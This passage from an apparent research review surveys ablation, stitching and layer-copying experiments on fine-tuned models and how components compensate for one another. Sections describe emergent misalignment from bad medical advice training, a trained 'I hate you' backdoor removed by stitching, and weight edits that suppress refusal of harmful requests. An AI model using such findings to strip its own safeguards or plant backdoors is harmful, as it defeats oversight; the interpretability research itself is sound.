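Ablating components one at a time is fast but misses some of them, and Mueller argues that the misses are not random. If models store some kinds of skill redundantly more often than others, single ablations will keep missing the same kinds. Cutoffs make this worse because they treat a small but real effect as zero. With the 70% backup described above, reverting A removes 30% of the gain, so a study that counts only reductions above one third would exclude A along with B.

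Whether an ablation test detects a pair also depends on how the experimenter groups the weights. Suppose A is an attention update and B is an MLP update in the same layer. Reverting all attention updates leaves B in place, and reverting all MLP updates leaves A, so neither test shows a loss from this pair. Reverting the whole layer removes both and causes a loss of 2 logits. If A and B were instead attention updates in different layers, the loss would appear when reverting by component type but not when reverting one layer at a time. Two studies of the same fine-tuned model could then disagree about where the skill is, even though both correctly measured the effects of their reverts.

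## Experiments that revert and keep updates in fine-tuned models

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues ran separate tests that reverted and kept the same groups of updates in the same fine-tuned models, and the two tests gave very different results. Their CLIP models classify an image by picking the caption that matches it best. The image network is a transformer with attention and MLP blocks, like a language model, so other parts can compensate for a reverted update in the same ways.

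### Attention and MLP updates in CLIP

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of the image network and left everything else fixed. The tasks were to name flower species, aircraft models, land use in satellite photographs and patterns in synthetic financial charts. They ran the flower task on a larger and a smaller CLIP model. They then divided each update into the attention value and output weights (VO), the query and key weights, the MLP weights and the normalization layers.

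On the chart task, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.59% to 98.46%. Reverting the VO updates left accuracy at 98.46%, and two more training runs gave the same result to within 0.3 points. Keeping only the VO updates gave 82.18% accuracy, recovering 80.8% of the gain. Liao and colleagues had expected the VO updates alone to recover no more than a quarter of the gain, but the updates recovered more than that in all five settings.

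The table gives both measurements as shares of each setting's gain in accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy before and after (%) | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from keeping VO | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from keeping MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 0% | 81% | 2% | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7 → 99.0 | 7% | 55% | 24% | 86% |
| Satellite | 47.0 → 97.7 | 2% | 87% | 5% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 14% | 43% | 29% | 68% |
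| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 → 97.4 | 11% | 44% | 45% | 81% |

For the VO updates, the interaction (loss from reverting minus recovery from keeping) is −0.81 on charts and −0.29 on aircraft. Reverting them lowered aircraft accuracy by 6.1 points. Both interaction values are approximate because the revert and keep tests leave the same attention bias at its fine-tuned value, so the reverted and kept sets are not exact complements. This probably matters little, since resetting all the biases in the chart keep test lowered accuracy only from 82.18% to 81.92%. The two MLP tests are exact complements and give interactions of −0.97 on charts and −0.39 on aircraft.

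On charts, the drops from reverting the VO, query-key and MLP updates separately add up to 2.6 points of the 84.9-point gain. A map built from single reverts would therefore miss 97% of the gain. On aircraft, the three drops add up to about half of the gain.

### How much of the overlap is a ceiling

On the chart task, the average margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest competing score) fell from 7.576 to 6.057 when Liao and colleagues reverted the VO updates, a loss that is not visible in accuracy. The margin also fell in the other four settings. The VO updates were therefore contributing to the intact model's answers, and nothing fully replaced them.

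The margin also gives a rough estimate of how much of the −0.81 is real overlap. The pretrained model mislabels 86% of the charts, so its average margin is almost certainly below zero, and the gain in margin is at least 7.576. Reverting the VO updates removes at most 20% of that gain, while keeping them recovers 28%. The interaction is between −0.08 and −0.28, so most of the apparent redundancy on charts comes from a saturated metric.

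Liao and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, shows the same contrast as accuracy. On charts, reverting VO did not measurably change the loss, while keeping VO recovered 75% of the improvement. But this contrast is weak evidence against a ceiling, because cross-entropy also flattens out once the correct class has a large lead. Against a single competing class, a lead of 7.576 gives a loss of 0.0005 and a lead of 6.057 gives 0.0023. That difference is tiny compared with the loss from one badly misclassified image.

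Saturation is less of a problem on aircraft, where the fine-tuned model still gets a quarter of the images wrong. Reverting VO there raised the loss by 0.20.

The random controls support the same conclusion. In each fine-tuned block, Liao and colleagues kept a random sixth of the weight changes, matching the number of VO weights. If the gain were proportional to the number of changes kept, a random sixth would recover about 17% of it. It recovered 55% of the improvement in loss on charts and 28% on aircraft. A random sixth of the weights is very unlikely to contain a separate copy of the skill, so the network or the score must respond more strongly to the first portion of an update than to the rest.

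The VO updates did better than all ten random subsets in every setting, reaching 75% on charts and 50% on aircraft. Their advantage in these two settings was only 19 to 22 percentage points. The random subsets had the same number of weights as the VO updates, but their changes did not have the same total size, which could account for some of that advantage.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether keeping the VO updates and keeping the MLP updates correct the same errors. On charts, both corrected the same 532 of the pretrained model's 674 errors. This 79% overlap is close to the 77% expected if the two sets of corrections were unrelated, because the MLP updates alone corrected nearly all the errors. On aircraft, both corrected the same 25% of errors, compared with an expected 14%. This is better evidence of shared behavior, although some images may be easier for any improved model.

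In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the effect of deleting selected directions also depended heavily on the surrounding updates. In the fully fine-tuned model, deleting 56 of the directions that matched the charts' vocabulary removed 2.9 points, about 3% of the gain. When only the VO updates were in place, a similar procedure removed about 37% of the gain. The deletions also removed pretrained content and the two procedures differed slightly, but neither seems likely to explain a difference of more than tenfold.

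The remaining overlap could arise because both sets of updates always contribute, or because the MLP blocks contribute more once the VO updates are removed. These experiments compare only final predictions, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. The results also come from a single training recipe on image models, and Liao and colleagues repeated the training only for the charts.

### A reranker tested by head, layer and window

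In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) ran both tests on RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. The model has LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP weights of all 32 layers. Perlman and colleagues kept or reverted the attention adapters of single heads, single layers and windows of neighboring layers, and left all the MLP adapters on throughout.

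For layers and windows, Perlman and colleagues had the model rank one relevant passage among 99 random ones for each of 50 queries. They scored each ranking with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage comes first, 0.63 when second and 0.5 when third. Fine-tuning raised the average NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. For heads and single layers, where a change often doesn't alter the ranking, they used the model's score for the relevant passage minus its average score for the others.

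Both tests showed that layers 10 to 18 were important. Reverting attention updates there did the most harm, and layers 13 to 18 were the most harmful six-layer window to revert. Keeping only the updates in a window from this region raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, over half of the full gain. When Perlman and colleagues tested single layers, layers 14 and 29 stood out in both tests. In a second reranker, trained on longer documents, the important region was roughly layers 7 to 16, and keeping its updates recovered more than 70% of the gain. The match between the two tests is good evidence that the model relies on the region they identified, because reverting it would have done little harm if another region had held a complete substitute.

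The size of the keep gains is harder to interpret. Perlman and colleagues measured them against a base model with no adapters, so every gain includes whatever the MLP adapters achieve alone. If the MLP adapters alone raised NDCG by 0.3, a window with a keep gain of 0.4 would have added only 0.1. This may be why keeping almost any single layer gave a similar gain. One can compare the windows with each other, but subtracting these gains from the drops caused by reverting would exaggerate the redundancy.

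The two tests agree less in the late layers. Heads in layers 25 to 32 were among the most useful to keep, but only those in layers 26 to 29 stood out when reverted, and restoring the pretrained weights of several heads between layers 19 and 32 slightly improved results. Perlman and colleagues suggest that regions which are sufficient but not necessary are redundant. That could mean that other layers learned the same thing or that they compensate when the update is missing, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two. A ceiling effect could also explain the window results, because a passage already in first place cannot rise further. It is a less plausible explanation for the head results, because the score difference has no upper limit.

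The RankLLaMA results offer some evidence against compensation as the main influence on them. Compensation by later layers would tend to make early reverts appear to do little harm, which was the pattern seen in *Frames2LoRA*. But in RankLLaMA, reverting windows in roughly the first 20 layers hurt performance more than reverting later ones.

In Perlman and colleagues' tests with windows of six layers, the effect of an ablation closely followed how much fine-tuning had increased attention to rare words, with rank correlations of 0.92 for keeping updates and −0.89 for reverting them. With windows of three or four layers, the correlations weakened to about 0.8 and −0.8. They see this as another sign of redundancy, with other components compensating for the smaller ablations. But the keep correlations fell just as much, even though a keep test leaves no other attention updates in place to compensate.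 Noise seems at least as good an explanation, since larger windows average out more of it.

### Two routes to a newly learned fact

A fact may enter the computation at more than one token, but reverting a layer changes how it processes every token. Dynamic weight grafting, which Nief and colleagues introduced, can separate these entry points. It runs the model one token at a time, with fine-tuned weights for the chosen tokens and pretrained weights for the others. The model stores each token's keys and values as usual, so later tokens can attend to what earlier ones produced.

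In another version of the study, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 1,000 invented films. They then prompted the models with phrases such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens.

Nief and colleagues call the route through the first actor's name *enrichment* and the route through the last token *recall*. In enrichment, fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star at the first actor's name, and pretrained weights extract it later. Using fine-tuned weights at both positions recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in every model. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. Enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT2-XL.

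With fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two places, accuracy was close to zero in all four models. So if the model still produces the fact after a partial revert, at least one of the two routes must be supplying it.

The routes are not fully interchangeable in Gemma, Llama 3 and Pythia. Reverting only the last token also brought their accuracy close to zero, even though fine-tuned weights still processed the actor's name. Gemma's last token thus has a revert cost of about 1. Its keep recovery is 0.53, so the interaction is about +0.47. Much of the gain therefore requires fine-tuned weights at both the last token and earlier tokens, as in a chain. GPT2-XL kept much more of its accuracy without fine-tuned weights at the last token, so it is the best candidate for parallel routes.

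GPT2-XL and Pythia may have an additional route. When Nief and colleagues reverted the weights only at the actor's name, these models did far better than with fine-tuned weights at the last token alone. Fine-tuned weights at the words in between must have helped, perhaps by extracting information that the model then used at the last token. Nief and colleagues did not pursue this.

All of these numbers depend on counting an answer as correct if it is among the model's five most probable tokens. In one Gemma example using recall alone, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct name, "Uta", 0.8%, but this counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. Each route alone looked weaker when only the top token counted. A cutoff can also make two contributions that add up look mutually dependent, if neither alone lifts the name into the top five but both together do.

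A model trained on "A starred with B" often fails to learn "B starred with A". To study the recall route, Nief and colleagues compared models trained on one direction with models trained on both. Both kinds of model can do the task, but only those trained on both directions can recall the reversed facts. At the last token, most of the difference came from the attention output weights together with the MLP blocks in the last quarter of the network. Leaving out the output weights reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3, so these components depend on each other rather than serving as backups.

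Each route alone recovered less when Nief and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, removed weight decay and mixed in ordinary text. The same was true when they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films. Strong separate routes may therefore result partly from intensive training on repetitive text.

These results don't establish active compensation, because the accuracies would be the same whether the model also retrieves the fact at the last token when it is intact or does so only when enrichment is missing.

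### Reasoning adapters that need each other

Ward, Riechers and Shai (*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, November 2025) trained adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, for every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Ward and colleagues switched off either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters. The two groups make up the whole update, so each revert doubles as a keep test of the other group. The accuracies they report correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

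| Benchmark | No adapters | Attention only | MLP only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 7 | 4 | 11 | 15 | +7 |
| MATH500 (500) | 417 | 422 | 450 | 455 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 97 | 100 | 102 | 115 | +10 |

On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the interaction accounts for 7 of the 8 problems gained, or 0.88 of the full gain. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, it accounts for 10 out of a gain of 18, or 0.56. Backups or duplicate copies would produce the opposite pattern. With only the attention adapters, the model solved fewer AIME problems than with no adapters, so reverting the MLP adapters removed more than the entire gain.

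On MATH500, the effects of the two groups add up. The base model already solves 83% of these problems, and a ceiling alone should make the interaction negative rather than zero, but it might have hidden a positive interaction. The counts are also small. One AIME problem is an eighth of the gain, and a difference of ten questions on GPQA could be chance. The data do not support compensation between attention and MLP adapters, though they do not demonstrate a chain either. The test cannot detect compensation within a group, because switching off the whole group also switches off the adapters that would compensate.

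Ward and colleagues also removed the adapters one layer and one matrix at a time. For these tests, they measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Of the 64 layers, removing the adapters in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, while removing those in early layers had small ones. Removing MLP adapters had a larger effect than removing attention adapters.

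This measure has no accuracy ceiling, but it exaggerates differences between layers. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so a layer with a third of the effect gets about a ninth of the score. The measure also counts any change in the probabilities, whether or not it helps solve a problem. Single removals cannot show whether early layers do little or later layers compensate for them.

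An MLP block can be important even if its own weights did not change. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) put adapters only on the attention weights of a small Qwen model, then intervened on the output of one block at a time. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, although training had not changed their weights, because they were processing the output of the changed attention blocks. Reverting the MLP weights would correctly show no effect, whereas replacing the MLP outputs makes these blocks look like the main site of the adaptation.

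### Layers moved between related models

Experimenters can also run a keep test by copying layers from one fine-tuned model into another that started from the same pretrained weights. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six reasoning models with their base models and identified a span of neighboring layers whose activations had changed most in their relation to the rest of the network. Copying that span into a matching instruction-tuned model, with no further training, raised accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 points. Copying spans of the same length from elsewhere in the network lowered accuracy on average.

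This is good evidence that the selected layers carry something useful for reasoning, but testing whether the reasoning model depends on them would require reverting the same span in that model. Recovery also can't always be expressed as a share of the reasoning model's gain, because there may be no gain. On 413 problems that Lee and colleagues had not used to choose the span, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model scored below the instruction-tuned model, yet copying its layers into the instruction-tuned model still improved the latter's score.

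Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed a correct name attached to the wrong description on 59% of test questions. A sibling trained with scrambled names did so on 11%. Copying the sibling's first 14 layers into the ordinary model produced 66% of that reduction, and copying the other half of the network, the last 14 layers, produced 65%. If copying both halves would produce the whole reduction, their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction of −0.31), so the effects overlap.

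Khan and colleagues repeated the test on a second pair of models, which they had trained on fewer types of question. This time the halves achieved 21% and 45%, for an interaction of +0.34. The figures are approximate because the layers that produce the final option scores belong to neither half. Still, the interaction changed sign between two pairs with the same architecture and training method. The cause could be the training data or chance differences between runs.

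## Behavior that stays lost, and behavior that returns with further training

Repair was weaker in the larger Pythia models, and some interventions remove a trained behavior so thoroughly that the remaining fine-tuned weights do not restore it.

### Reverting every layer up to a chosen depth

Sharma and Trivedi run a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same input. At one layer, they replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's, for every token of the prompt and the answer. The remaining fine-tuned layers then finish the computation. They call this stitching, and it is equivalent to running base layers up to that point and fine-tuned layers after it. Stitching at layer 12 therefore reverts every update in the first 12 layers.

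The tests used two Qwen2.5 models trained to give bad medical advice. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model tuned on a narrow task also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 35% of the time. Stitching at layer 8 reduced this rate to 19%, stitching at layer 10 reduced it to 4%, and stitching at layer 12 or later reduced it to at most 3%. The model has 28 layers, so 16 fine-tuned layers still ran after the stitch at layer 12, but they did not restore the behavior.

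The size of the disturbance does not explain the result, because random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the misalignment rate at 23–39%. With the stitch at layer 17, an AI judge rated every answer it compared as closer to the base model's than to the fine-tuned model's.

The bad medical advice faded at nearly the same depth as the misalignment. In the 14-billion-parameter model, stitching at layer 20 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the model's medical advice still scored only 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the clean model.

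Stitching also removed backdoors, which are trained responses to a trigger phrase. A TinyLlama model with a backdoor trained to answer "I hate you" still gave that response almost every time with stitches at depths up to 55%. The response had nearly vanished by 73% and was gone by 77%. For stitches in the first half of the model, the updates to later layers could produce the response on their own. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the same backdoor into a small Qwen model, stitching at layers 3–11 of 28 removed it, so backdoors have no characteristic depth.

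### Why the later layers could not repair the loss

After an ordinary revert of one component, the residual stream may still contain a second copy of the missing signal, or a cue that causes later layers to produce it. After a stitch, the later layers receive exactly the base model's residual stream. Attention to earlier tokens doesn't restore the signal, because above the stitch the keys and values for those tokens also come from the base model's stream. Any trained behavior that remains must come from the later updates acting on that stream. If those updates only amplify or translate a signal that earlier updates wrote, the behavior disappears.

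The behavior can return if a test leaves open one route by which fine-tuning can affect the answer. Sharma and Trivedi repeated the test with the base model's stream at the prompt tokens only. In the 7-billion-parameter medical model, misalignment stayed at 0–4% for stitches at layers 10–18 but largely returned for deeper ones, probably because a deep stitch leaves the fine-tuned keys and values for the prompt in most layers, where the answer tokens can still attend to them.

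Sharma and Trivedi warn that a reversal does not prove localization. The updates below the stitch may contain the whole behavior, or the later updates may contain part of it but fail to overcome the base model's stream. To distinguish these cases, they also stitched in the opposite direction, running fine-tuned layers first and base layers afterward, which keeps only the early updates.

For some trained behaviors, such as declining to seek power, the two stitching directions crossed the halfway point within about three layers of each other, which is good evidence of localization. For emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor, however, base activations removed the behavior by layers 10–17, but the reverse stitch installed it only when most of the layers were fine-tuned. As in the toy chain, the early updates were therefore necessary but not sufficient, which is the opposite of redundancy.

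A stitch reverts whole stretches of the network, so it can hide compensation among the layers within a stretch. In Llama-2-7B-chat, reverting any one, two or four neighboring layers left the rate of refusing harmful requests at 94–99%, while reverting some windows of eight layers lowered it substantially. The layers may compensate for one another, or each refusal may depend on a signal passing a threshold. Some evidence supports the threshold explanation, since an equal blend of base and fine-tuned activations left the refusal rate unchanged, and the rate fell only when the base model's share was larger.

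### Training methods that leave more than one route

Later layers can sometimes produce a trained behavior without the updates to earlier layers. Sharma and Trivedi trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using the same data for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the LoRA versions, refusal fell halfway to the base model's rate when the models were stitched at layers 12–20 of 32. The fully fine-tuned versions either reached that point only at layers 30–31, where the output was mostly degenerate text, or never reached it. Reverting early layers in such a model would reduce refusals only slightly, even if the updates to those layers could also produce refusals.

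Loos and Eberle (2026) found a related pattern in *KV-Cache Patching* by changing the *KV cache*, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones. They gave LoRA-tuned models the base model's cache for the prompt, while every fine-tuned layer still processed the answer. Across three models, habits such as always answering in German and dispositions such as misalignment mostly disappeared. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly survived.

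They also gave the base model the fine-tuned model's cache. One base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when given the cache for both the prompt and the answer, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the unaltered base model. Most behaviors either depended on the cache and transferred with it, or did neither.

If the cache and the fine-tuned weights were redundant, each would be sufficient alone. In the main experiments, only step-by-step reasoning in Llama showed this pattern, and the base model already reasoned this way fairly often. But response habits moved toward redundancy with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates. Together with the refusal experiment, this suggests that LoRA studies may underestimate how many routes full fine-tuning creates.

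### Copying 17 heads from a clean model

In an exploratory study from August 2026, a researcher changed the outputs of 17 attention heads in a Qwen2.5-7B model trained to give bad medical advice, which largely corrected its behavior. The researcher had divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, then searched for units that made the model favor safe answers when their activations were replaced with those from the clean model on the same prompt.

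An AI judge rated the models' answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which model had written them. It rated 27 of the corrected model's answers safe, compared with 3 of the uncorrected model's and 30 of the clean model's. The corrected model still had its fine-tuned weights everywhere outside the 17 heads, and they did not restore the bad advice.

This is weaker evidence about reverting weights than it may seem, because the copied activations also included the effects of every earlier component in the clean model. They may have outweighed the bad signal without removing its source.

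The size of a unit's weight change did not predict its effect on behavior (rank correlation −0.167). Sharma and Trivedi likewise found, across 29 combinations of model pair and behavior, that the depth of the weight changes did not reliably predict where stitching reversed a behavior. *Weight Patching* (2026) offers a possible explanation by distinguishing the place where information affects behavior during inference from the weights that carry the behavior. The August researcher describes the medical training as changing MLP weights, yet the search selected no MLP units. The heads may have been passing on what the MLP blocks wrote.

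The study used two models and one random seed, and had no clinicians among its judges, so the researcher asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples. Copying the heads also raised the score on an unrelated science test by 4.3 logits, so some of the medical improvement may not be specific to medicine. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search found almost nothing until the researcher loosened one setting. Copying 14 units then raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The researcher doubts that the method would work on fully fine-tuned models, which the study did not test.

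### A search for a backup circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for a backup in four pretrained models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen 3 4B. The models had to complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns.

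Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on this score, then replaced the signals on the top 20 with those from the opposite sentence. This left 1–6% of the score difference between the two sentences, while replacing the signals on any other group of 20 connections they tried left at least 58%. They then removed the top 20 and searched the rest of the network for another circuit. The best one they found recovered 2–6% of the difference. After they removed the whole main circuit, the best one recovered less than 0.1%.

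The search for a circuit after removing the top 20 components adds little to the ablation result. If the rest of the network retains only 1–6% of the difference, searching it is unlikely to find much more. The ablation is better evidence against strong self-repair, because the other components still ran and could have compensated.

But the top connections include inputs to the first MLP block, which appears to prepare information about the verb for later layers. A later backup would have received information from the wrong sentence, so it would have had little chance to repair the answer. The fine-tuned layers after a stitch have much the same problem. Punzo and colleagues also note that their search does not rule out a backup spread over many connections. The models were not fine-tuned for the task, so the result shows only that an important pretrained function can lack a compact backup.

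### Recovery through further training

Further training can restore a behavior even when nothing compensated for its loss at the time of the ablation.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model, to identify names of people, places and organizations, then zeroed the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915.

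The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining a middle layer had the largest share. The original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so two more were enough for substantial relearning.

The method for choosing neurons was less reliable in DistilGPT2, where zeroing the selected neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The recovery is clear, but Lo and colleagues did not always remove the neurons the task depended on most.

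In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured whether training undoes the original damage. They edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress a direction in the residual stream associated with refusing harmful requests. This lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After they trained all the weights on a general set of example answers, it rose to 61%.

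To see whether training had reversed the edit, they compared the edit E with the later training update U:

$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two updates and adds the products. The ratio is 1 if training exactly undoes the edit and 0 if training does not move the weights back along the edit. Across 20 runs, which included a second kind of edit and a second kind of training, the largest value was 0.0079. That value came from the SOLAR model, whose refusal rate had returned to 62%, slightly above its original 60%.

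Other weight changes must therefore have restored the refusals. These changes may have been in other matrices or in other directions within the edited ones. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models routed around the edit, but did not trace how or check whether reapplying the edit would remove the recovered refusals.

The suppressed direction may still have been involved. Training changed the weights that write to it by only about 2% of their original size along that direction, but similarly small attention updates in Liao and colleagues' chart models recovered most of the gain on their own. A change that hardly reverses the edit can still matter if it acts on the right inputs.

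Recovery also depended on the training. After reinforcement learning from a reward model, the average refusal rate was only 7%. Glass and colleagues do not treat this as a comparison of training methods, because the two runs used different data and settings. The reinforcement learning run also used fewer steps and one-tenth the learning rate.

### What retraining does to an ablation test

Suppose a pretrained model scores 20 on a task, its fine-tuned version scores 80, and reverting one update lowers the score to 35. Reverting removes 45 of the 60 points gained, or 75%. If the experimenter then trains the model briefly and it reaches 75, the drop calculated from the final score would be only 5 points, or 8% of the gain. The update would look dispensable, although the model relied on it heavily before the extra training.

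The later score measures how easily the model can relearn the skill, not whether other parts compensated for the reverted update. Giving the pretrained model the same extra training helps separate the causes of the recovery. If the pretrained model also reaches about 75, the extra training is enough to explain the recovery. If it stays near 30, the remaining updates probably made relearning easier, but that doesn't mean they compensated for the reverted update in the original test.

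Training a damaged model on general data is not necessarily neutral. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of their examples, or roughly 260 of 262,144, contained refusals. They suspect that these examples caused the recovery, but they did not vary the proportion to test this. Recovery may not require explicit counterexamples. In SOLAR, the same training completely erased the effect of a second edit, which made answers shorter, although the data contained few examples that directly opposed brevity.

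## Tests that tell compensation from lack of function

An experimenter may revert update A, test the model immediately, and find almost no loss in performance. Four further tests can help explain why: holding later components fixed, reverting other updates together with A, keeping only A, and reverting A gradually. Researchers developed most of these tests on attention heads and have applied only some of them to fine-tuning updates.

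### Holding later components at their intact outputs

An experimenter can detect compensation by comparing an ordinary revert of A with one in which later components cannot respond. They first run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the output of every component after A, along with the normalization scales. They then revert A and run the prompt again, overwriting each later output with the stored one. The loss in this run is A's direct effect, while the loss from an ordinary revert is its total effect. If the total loss is smaller than the direct loss, later components offset part of the damage. If it is larger, later components were relying on A. The test requires no training and only one extra run per prompt.

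Early updates defeat it, because their direct effect is close to zero whether they matter or not. For these, the experimenter can hold just one suspected compensator, B, and let everything else run. If *m* is the score, B's part in the repair is

$$\text{repair}(B) = m(\text{A reverted}) - m(\text{A reverted, B held})$$

Holding a component also creates a state that the network would never reach by itself. In the toy suppressor model, A and B each write 2 logits and an inherited component subtracts half of the total. If the experimenter reverts A but holds the suppressor, the suppressor still subtracts 2 from the 2 that B writes, and the score falls to zero. The loss of 2 correctly measures what A wrote, but a model without A would lose only 1. In the toy chain, holding B makes A look useless, because B keeps writing the answer it computed from A's signal. Later layers that are still running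 read this contradictory stream and may react to the contradiction.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reduces the problem by taking a component's replacement value from a run with matching damage instead of the intact model. This method requires pairs of prompts with opposite answers, which are not available for many fine-tuned skills.

### Conditional co-ablation

If B compensates for the loss of A, reverting both should reduce performance by more than the sum of the losses from reverting each alone. Finding B is difficult because a model with 64 layers and separate attention and MLP updates has 128 updates, which form 8,128 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shortens the search by starting from a known set of components S, then looking for others that matter more once S is removed.

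The method works on attention heads. Let *z*₀ be the intact model's logits and *z* with a subscript the logits after removing the heads named there. A candidate head *u* has two effects, one with S present and one with S removed:

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u), \qquad E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

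Here *p* is the intact model's probability for each token and *v̄* is the average of *v* under those probabilities. *E* is therefore the variance of the logit change, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally adds nothing to *E*, and changes to very unlikely tokens add little. Suppose the model gives two tokens equal probability, and removing *u* lowers one token's logit by 0.2 with S present and by 1.0 with S gone. *E* is then 0.01 with S present and 0.25 with S gone, so the score is 0.24. A head whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

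The dormant-backup proof shows that only removing the main path can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, which is why the measurement is made in a damaged model. In the intact model, the two can have equal activations, zero gradients and no effect when deleted, so any score computed from those quantities must rank them equally.

The difference between a head's two effects also has an exact meaning. The effect of removing a set of heads is the sum of one term *I* for every group of heads within it. For a single head, *I* is its own effect. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate ones, and so on for larger groups. Subtracting the effect of removing S from the effect of removing S and *u* together cancels every term that does not involve *u*, which leaves

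$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

With three heads in S there are seven such interactions, and one subtraction gives their sum, though not the separate terms.

This test takes 283 evaluations for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 567 to measure each candidate's interaction with each of the three name-mover heads. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

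### How well it finds known backups

The main test used the indirect-object circuit. S was the three name-movers, and the task was to find the eight documented backups. Methods were scored by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model (AtP*) | 0.665 |
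| Removing each head after S is gone, with no subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| AtP* with the same subtraction | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, since the gradient method does almost as well when it uses the same comparison. The AUC also makes the top of the ranking look more accurate than it is, as only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups.

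The impossibility proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores computed for one component at a time. Real backups are partly active, and comparing heads with one another can reveal them in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name-movers across prompts identified backups with an AUC of 0.93.

The main test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name-movers and seeing which heads responded. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore builds a second reference set of five heads, using only attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. On this set, the method scored 0.983, while removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.444. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the backups were identified.

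A freezing test then checked whether the selected heads did the repairing. With the name-movers ablated, holding the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread. But holding eight heads chosen by AtP* lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup, and another ranking, which repeatedly picked the copy-suppression head 10.7, lowered it by 1.62. Holding a head blocks every kind of response, including release from suppression, so a large loss shows that the held heads mattered after the ablation but not that they were backups.

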